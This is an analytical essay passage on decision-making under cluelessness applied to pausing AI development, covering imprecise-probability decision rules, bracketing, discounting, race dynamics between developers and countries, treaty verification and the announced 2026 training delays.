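Greaves describes harder cases, in which there are some reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may harm the environment, or it may produce more inventions. Foreign funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. The arguments that the world has too many people are very different from the arguments that it has too few, so indifference gives no reason to treat good and bad long-run effects as equally likely.

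Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares the same bed-net charity with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of $7,500 each. The bed nets save a young child's life for around $4,500, but either gift might also slightly change the risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at today's population, and ρ = 0, a change in that risk of about 1 in 140 trillion matters as much as one child's life. Nobody can say that the gifts' effects on the risk differ by less than that, or which gift would leave it lower. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about the total good may therefore have no reason to prefer the bed nets. He is inclined to believe that they are better anyway, but says he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports this belief while giving serious weight to the long run and to the depth of our ignorance.

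### An example with an AI pause

There are also strong reasons both for and against pausing AI development. A pause would give safety researchers more time, which greatly lowers the risk in Gan's scenario, and would give governments more time to agree on rules. But a less careful developer might take the lead, and the world would be exposed for longer to dangers that safe AI could help end.

Suppose a pause changes the long-run value of the future by either +100 or −100, and going ahead brings a certain near-term gain of 5. If θ is the probability that the pause turns out well, its expected value is 100θ − 100(1 − θ), or 200θ − 100, so the pause is better if θ is above 0.525. Suppose also that the evidence only narrows θ to between 0.4 and 0.6. Greaves and Mogensen represent this state of belief with imprecise probabilities, meaning the whole set of probabilities that the evidence leaves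 open. The expected value of the pause then ranges from −20 to +20, so the certain gain of 5 doesn't settle the choice.

The main decision rules for imprecise probabilities disagree about what to do next:

| Rule | What it allows | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless another is better at every probability in the range | Either |
| Liberal rule | Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |
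| Restrictive rule | Only an option that is best at every probability in the range | Neither |
| Supervaluational rule | A definite answer only where all the probabilities agree | No definite answer |
| Γ-maxmin | The option with the highest worst-case expected value | Go ahead |

Γ-maxmin recommends going ahead, because its worst case of 5 is better than the pause's worst case of −20. But this recommendation depends on which option is uncertain. If the pause were worth exactly 0 and going ahead brought both the gain of 5 and the long-run gamble, the worst cases would be 0 for the pause and −15 for going ahead. The rule would then recommend the pause, even though the difference between the options would be the same at every probability. Mogensen objects that the rule requires extreme pessimism.

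He thinks maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out. It always agrees with the liberal rule when there are only two options, but with three they can disagree. Suppose a donor has to choose between a campaign for a pause, a campaign against it and a project that wastes the money. Depending on the probability used, the first campaign is worth between −20 and +20, and the second is always worth the opposite amount. The wasteful project is worth −1. At every probability, one of the campaigns is better than wasting the money, so the liberal rule forbids the waste. Maximality allows it because neither campaign is better at every probability.

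Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) uses such cases to argue that clueless people can still reject some options. Tossing a coin between the two campaigns has an expected value of 0 whatever θ is, so it always beats an option worth −1. This is a good argument against wasting money, but it doesn't help to choose between the campaigns. Jesse Clifton, a judge of an essay competition that Thornley won, objects that an option that is best at one probability may be terrible at another (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

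### Why discounting makes the problem smaller

A high rate of pure time preference gives the long-run gamble so little weight that the near-term gain can decide the choice. In the table, the +100 or −100 arrives 200 years from now.

| ρ | Expected value of the pause today | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 to +20 | Unclear |
| 0.1% | −16 to +16 | Unclear |
| 0.5% | −7.4 to +7.4 | Unclear |
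| 1% | −2.7 to +2.7 | Go ahead |
| 3% | −0.05 to +0.05 | Go ahead |

Discounting also reduces the bed-net problem. At ρ = 1%, a change in extinction risk must be about 1 in 18 billion to matter as much as one child's life, which is about 7,500 times the change needed at ρ = 0.

This doesn't justify discounting, because a choice being easier if later welfare mattered less is no evidence that it does matter less. How far away an effect is in time is also a poor guide to how uncertain we are about it. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, point out that people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. If the pause decided within ten years whether AI caused a catastrophe, its expected value at ρ = 3% would still range from about −15 to +15, and the planner would be almost as stuck as before. Even someone who counts only people now alive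 can face this problem, since AI could kill them or save them. Discounting would also give almost no weight to a disaster 500 years away, even if everyone could foresee it and knew how to prevent it.

### Insisting on a single probability

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the planner to assign a value to θ and act on it. Everyone has to choose in the end, and Greaves notes that people manage to decide whether to have children or change jobs despite much the same ignorance.

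Mogensen reports a stronger argument from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. If your probabilities for the claim range from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to +$10. Maximality therefore lets you refuse the first bet and then the second, forgoing the guaranteed $5. But if you know both offers are coming, you can apply the rule to whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both is better than refusing both at every probability, so maximality rules out refusing both. Elga's case supports planning ahead more strongly than it supports requiring a single probability.

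The single number can decide the matter without any evidence behind it. A planner would go ahead at 0.52 and pause at 0.53, though nothing known about AI could justify choosing one figure over the other. The options are not simply tied either, because raising the near-term gain from 5 to 6 would break a tie, but here it leaves the choice as unclear as before.

Aldred and Tremlett describe an intermediate proposal by Magnus Vinding, in which preferences come in degrees. The degree is the gap between the midpoints of the two ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. In the example this is (5 − 0)/20, or a preference of 0.25 for going ahead. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) considers a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for the chance that a pause lowers existential risk. The expected value of the pause then runs from −10 to +30, and Vinding's formula gives a preference of 0.25 for pausing.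 So moving the range by five percentage points reverses the recommendation, and Clifton doubts that anyone can estimate the ends of the range even that precisely. A best guess is reasonable when a decision can't wait. A government that uses one should also publish the results at both ends of the range, so that people can see how far the evidence was from settling the question.

### Setting aside the unclear effects

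Many people would respond to Mogensen's comparison by ignoring the speculative effects and buying the bed nets. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a decision rule called bracketing. In their example, the nets are worth 10 to a child with malaria and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets. The expected total ranges from −60 to 15 for the nets and is 6 for the wish. Bracketing leaves out the future people, because nobody can tell which gift is better for them, and compares 10 with 1.

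Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each person separately and ignores everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, which can give absurd results. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and also gives 10 to either Bob or Cat, depending on some unknown event. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would have got nothing under A. B has the higher total whatever happens. But the comparison is unclear for Bob alone and for Cat alone, so only Ann counts and the rule favours A. Top-down bracketing avoids this by using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so it favours B.

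Under both versions, someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so could make a series of trades that leaves them with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that would clearly be rejected at some step under ordinary consequentialism.

An entry in the same essay competition defends the bottom-up version by arguing that moral reasons come from individual people, and that Ann is the only one with a definite complaint. Mogensen, another of the judges, replies that the answer may depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet. This is a serious difficulty because Lenman's problem began with acts that change who will exist. A third judge, Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, points out that the bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If each of those effects is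 clear on its own, bottom-up bracketing has to count them all, and the total is unclear again.

In the pause example, both versions recommend going ahead, as long as future people count as a single group. But the recommendation is fragile:

| Range for θ | Expected effect of the pause on future people | Bracketing recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.6 | −2 to +20 | Going ahead |
| 0.51 to 0.6 | +2 to +20 | Nothing |
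| 0.53 to 0.6 | +6 to +20 | The pause |

In the first row, bracketing lets a near-term gain of 5 outweigh a long-run effect that is almost certainly positive in expectation, and it would do the same if the gain were 0.01. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over longtermism. That follows if people are clueless about the long run, but when the range is mostly on one side of zero, ignoring it discards useful evidence.

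### Keeping choices open

Another response is to postpone the decision and learn more, which has option value. Suppose a study costs 1 and reveals for certain whether the pause would turn out well. The planner would then pause if so and otherwise go ahead. The expected value is 42 if θ is 0.4 and 61 if it is 0.6, far better than either option without the study. The study is the best choice under every decision rule in the table above, so the imprecision no longer matters. It remains the best choice at every probability in the range if it gives the right answer at least 64% of the time.

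We don't know how often a study of the long-run effect would be right. There is no record of forecasts that far ahead, so its reliability could be anywhere from 50% upward. We can learn more about nearer-term questions that the long-run effect depends on, such as whether safety research speeds up during a pause or whether rivals pause too.

Keeping some choices open can also close others. While the study runs, AI development either continues or stops. Stopping preserves the choice of never building a dangerous system, but it may permanently give up the choice of who builds one first. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) mentions saving resources until the situation is clearer as a candidate for a robustly good policy, but this is easier to defend for a donor's money than for a whole industry.

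### Is extinction an exception?

Longtermists often reply that some outcomes are clear enough to act on. Extinction, for example, would be very bad, and its effects would probably last. Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable probability estimate would imply that $100 spent on AI risk work saves only 0.001 lives in expectation.

But we can know that extinction is bad without knowing which acts make it less likely. Kollin and colleagues cite examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research on new pathogens might help people build weapons, and even publicising a danger might give someone the idea of causing harm that way.

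These examples show that each measure needs its own assessment, not that we are clueless about all of them. The sizes of the possible effects matter as well as the odds. If a measure's chance of helping could be as low as 0.4, it still lowers the expected risk as long as the reduction if it helps is more than 1.5 times the increase if it does harm. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases plausibly passes this test, since it is hard to see how it could do comparable harm. A pause is much less clear, because the delay could help safety researchers or a reckless rival.

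### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these ranges cover only the considerations that people have thought of. DiGiovanni argues that our unawareness of the others makes impartial comparisons impossible. In his view, we can prefer one act to another for the good of everyone only if we have some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the first act a higher expected value. But we understand the consequences too coarsely to know whether it would. He adds that people concerned with the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good act look bad, and that there are probably more to discover.

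Even a small amount of unawareness can make the choice unclear. Suppose the known arguments put θ between 0.55 and 0.65. The expected value of the pause is then between 10 and 30, which is clearly better than 5. Now add a 20% chance that something nobody has thought of decides the result, in which case the probability of a good outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The range widens to between −12 and +44, and the choice is unclear again. Any chance above about 4.5% would also make it unclear.

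If the unknown considerations were equally likely to help or harm, the range would be 8 to 24 and the pause would still be better. MacAskill and others argue for treating them this way. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consideration would change our beliefs about the rest and upset the balance. That is true, but a belief can be balanced today even if tomorrow's evidence will shift it. He argues more convincingly that the considerations people notice are a biased sample, which gives specific reasons to expect the unknown ones to lean one way or the other, but there is no agreed way to weigh those reasons. Even so, allowing every probability from 0 to 1 seems excessive. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown considerations, the pause in this example would be worth between 4 and 28, so the result would be only barely in doubt.

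Another objection is that ordinary decisions also involve incomplete models and surprises. DiGiovanni answers that people understand the main causes in everyday life and have a record of success there, but have neither when judging the total good of the universe. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), replies that nobody knows where trustworthy best guesses end and cluelessness begins. The lack of a sharp boundary makes DiGiovanni's universal conclusion hard to accept, though it doesn't refute him. Preventing a pandemic next year is much more like an everyday decision than designing institutions for a civilisation spread across the galaxy is.

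The competition that Thornley won invited essays attacking this argument and received 76. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. That is limited evidence that the argument is sound, because all three judges had published work developing the problem of cluelessness.

DiGiovanni notes that honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about the long run. A company whose best guess favoured launching a dangerous system against the public's wishes would then have a reason not to launch it, and could not honestly claim that a long-run benefit outweighed that reason. A commenter on *Cluelessness* thinks the argument makes no practical difference, because if it is wrong, people should carry on with whatever seemed best, and if it is right, no other act is better, but this reasoning works only if nothing except total consequences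 matters.

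## When rival developers decide instead of one planner

In the growth and timing models, a single planner makes the decisions and counts everyone's losses. Companies and governments compete with one another, and each bears only part of the harm it could cause.

Suppose a delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same reduction is worth $10 billion in market value. Counting the lives of 100,000 owners and staff would add only another $10 billion. If the delay costs the company $50 billion, it has a financial reason to refuse, even though the public benefit is almost 700 times the cost.

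Fear of losing a race makes the risk reduction needed to justify waiting much larger still. A company that cares only about winning the market can use the impersonal planner's waiting threshold, (ρ + h)(1 − p), where ρ is the company's discount rate, h is the yearly hazard that a rival launches first and takes the market, and p is the launch risk. With a launch risk of 20%, a discount rate of 10% and a 50% chance of losing the race within a year, the threshold is 63 percentage points a year. A six-week delay would have to lower the risk by about 7 points, compared with 0.2 points for a planner who doesn't discount and acts for people alive today. Cutting the company's discount rate to zero only lowers the threshold to 55 points a year, so discounting explains little of its reluctance to wait.

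When several developers can launch, the one most willing to take the risk decides for everybody. In Jones's launch model, someone with γ close to 1 accepts a 35% risk of extinction for 10% growth, while someone with γ = 2 refuses anything above 4.9%. Developers can also misjudge the risk. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

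### A pause that both sides want and neither will start

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a game in which two countries each choose whether to advance or pause. Each values its own survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, and they share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

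If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, leaving its rival with 0.6.

| Payoff to a country that | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Advancing pays more whatever the rival does, so both countries advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

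Gan has no evidence for the values of 1 and 4, and a lower discount rate could change them. Suppose that survival brings a constant flow of welfare for ever, that control is a one-off prize, and that survival is worth 1 when ρ is 3%. It is then worth 5 at ρ = 0.6% and 10 at ρ = 0.3%, which gives these payoffs:

| ρ | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
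| 0.6% | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.3% | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

When ρ is 0.3%, each country pauses whatever the other does. At 0.6%, a country would rather keep pausing than join a race, because joining makes catastrophe more likely. An impatient rival can exploit this by advancing, expecting the patient country not to respond. Patience therefore solves the problem only if both countries are patient enough. If control would last as long as survival does, a lower ρ raises the value of control along with the value of survival, so the temptation to advance remains.

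### How long one country can pause alone

Gan applies the game to the same AI Futures Project scenario as in his paper on risk ceilings, but adds a foreign follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let a be the monthly progress from its own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that learning closes each month. If the follower's own research runs at a steady pace, a leader that stops stays ahead for

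T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a) months

The follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so a six-month lead lasts longer than six months. In the full model, where research speeds up, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, and learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its initial progress. The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment, not a measurement, and Gan calculated the 81% from it. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and nothing to copy would close the same six-month lag in 4.4 months.

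The effect of a pause, during which computing power again moves to safety research, depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's programme:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the other programme runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
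| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A 12-month joint pause lowers the first figure to 27%, hardly better than the 29% the leader can achieve alone. The main benefit of an agreement comes after the first year, when a leader acting alone would fall behind. A 36-month joint pause would lower the risk to 2.3%.

The last column shows how much the results depend on Gan's explicit assumption that the winner can make everyone safe. If that assumption is false, a leader should want its rival to be good at safety. A follower whose safety research was as productive as the leader's would reduce the 94% to 62%.

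How a country slows down also matters. Gan finds that a domestic ceiling on monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up and adds its own risk. This is a serious reason for caution about the ceilings in his earlier paper, which did not include a foreign rival.

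### How long a joint pause can hold

A country that has agreed to pause can still cheat. It gets 2.5 if it keeps its word, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if it cheats and the other side finds out and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation.

Inspectors have to catch a secret programme before it catches up with the leader, and they have less time the longer the pause lasts. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while capability research stands still. A secret programme that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. Inspection has to become more intensive to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and eventually it costs more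 than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cannot start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
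| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

These dates depend on invented payoffs and inspection costs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking the leader, even briefly, is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable. Only growth in computing power shortens that time, so a treaty that also stopped both sides from adding chips would keep it from shrinking.

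A high discount rate makes a pause harder to enforce. The penalty for cheating comes after the decision to cheat, so deterring an impatient government requires a higher chance of discovery. Very high risk also makes enforcement harder. If Gan replaces the game's probabilities with the scenario's own, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheat. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

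### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to backfire. Work could continue underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, where there is less public oversight. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in capabilities when it ends. Rules could turn into box-ticking, enforcement could lead toward totalitarian control, and a campaign for a pause could provoke a backlash that sidelines safety researchers.

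A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because the next few minutes seem so important. A government that discounts the immediate future this steeply might postpone every launch date as it arrived. He thinks competition would usually prevent that, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. It is also short, because the leading developers are only months apart.

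Supporters of a pause have answers to several of these points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. This would leave nowhere to do the work legally and would keep chips and algorithms from accumulating. It would also need the strongest enforcement, which increases the danger of excessive state power. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and training allowed only in audited data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor's *View* that people have to avoid the risks of AI to benefit from the growth it brings. The Semafor columnist adds that existing AI could support years of growth during a pause.

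Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe almost certain. With Bostrom's life expectancies and no discounting, a five-year pause that starts from a 95% risk helps people alive today if it lowers the risk by just 0.3 percentage points. If the risk starts at 5%, the pause would not be worthwhile for them even if it eliminated the risk, because about 12% of them would die during the wait. If future generations also count, with ρ = 0 and a 0.1% yearly hazard from other causes, the pause would be worthwhile at 5% if it lowered the risk by half a percentage point.

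### The delays of 2026

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation. He says the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

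The effect on AI progress is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. Research, which is most of the work, continues while the training run waits. Likewise, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but that need not have slowed research on later models.

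Bostrom's planner paused for 15 months in the example with fast early safety progress, about 180 times as long as two and a half days. Gan's leader paused for 12 months. But a short delay needs only a small benefit to justify it. At a launch risk of 20%, delaying the launch by two and a half days is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by about 0.013 percentage points. Six weeks of extra work on security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, so even such a short delay may well be worthwhile.

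Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. These delays are closer to the pauses in the timing models, but the longer wait brings back the problem of the foreign rival. In Gan's model, a rule that makes researchers use older models raises the global risk from 80% to 87% if the follower doesn't adopt it too.

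Outsiders also can't verify a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Rivals therefore have little reason to slow down in return.

### The argument from less careful rivals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a company that refuses to build advanced AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. In the November essay he again calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic's strategy is to stay at the frontier and get companies to compete on safety.

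The careful developer's argument for staying in the race is sound if the rival's behaviour is fixed. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 20% risk and a careless one's 40%, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 30%, and it rises to 40% if the careful developer drops out. But if the careless developer is neglecting safety because of the race, and would reduce its risk to 25% without a close competitor, dropping out lowers the overall risk from 30% to 25%.

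In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, and that it could set the same example from second place. Any developer can also make Amodei's argument about its rivals. If each believes its own system is safer than the others, each has a reason to speed up, even though they can't all be right.

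Gan's scenario partly supports the reply. When both countries race at full speed, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk and the follower's for 13. The leader can also pause for up to a year without losing its place, so fear of the follower justifies refusing to stop alone for many years, but not refusing a pause that short. A single American company has much less room to pause than the country does, because its domestic competitors are closer behind.

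The developers describe the problem this way too. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* prints in full a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's government dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

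Lifland proposes pausing at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and trying very hard for a joint slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing. This plan accounts for the danger from a careless rival without assuming that the rival will refuse to slow down. In Gan's scenario, the United States would have at most a year to find out whether China would agree.
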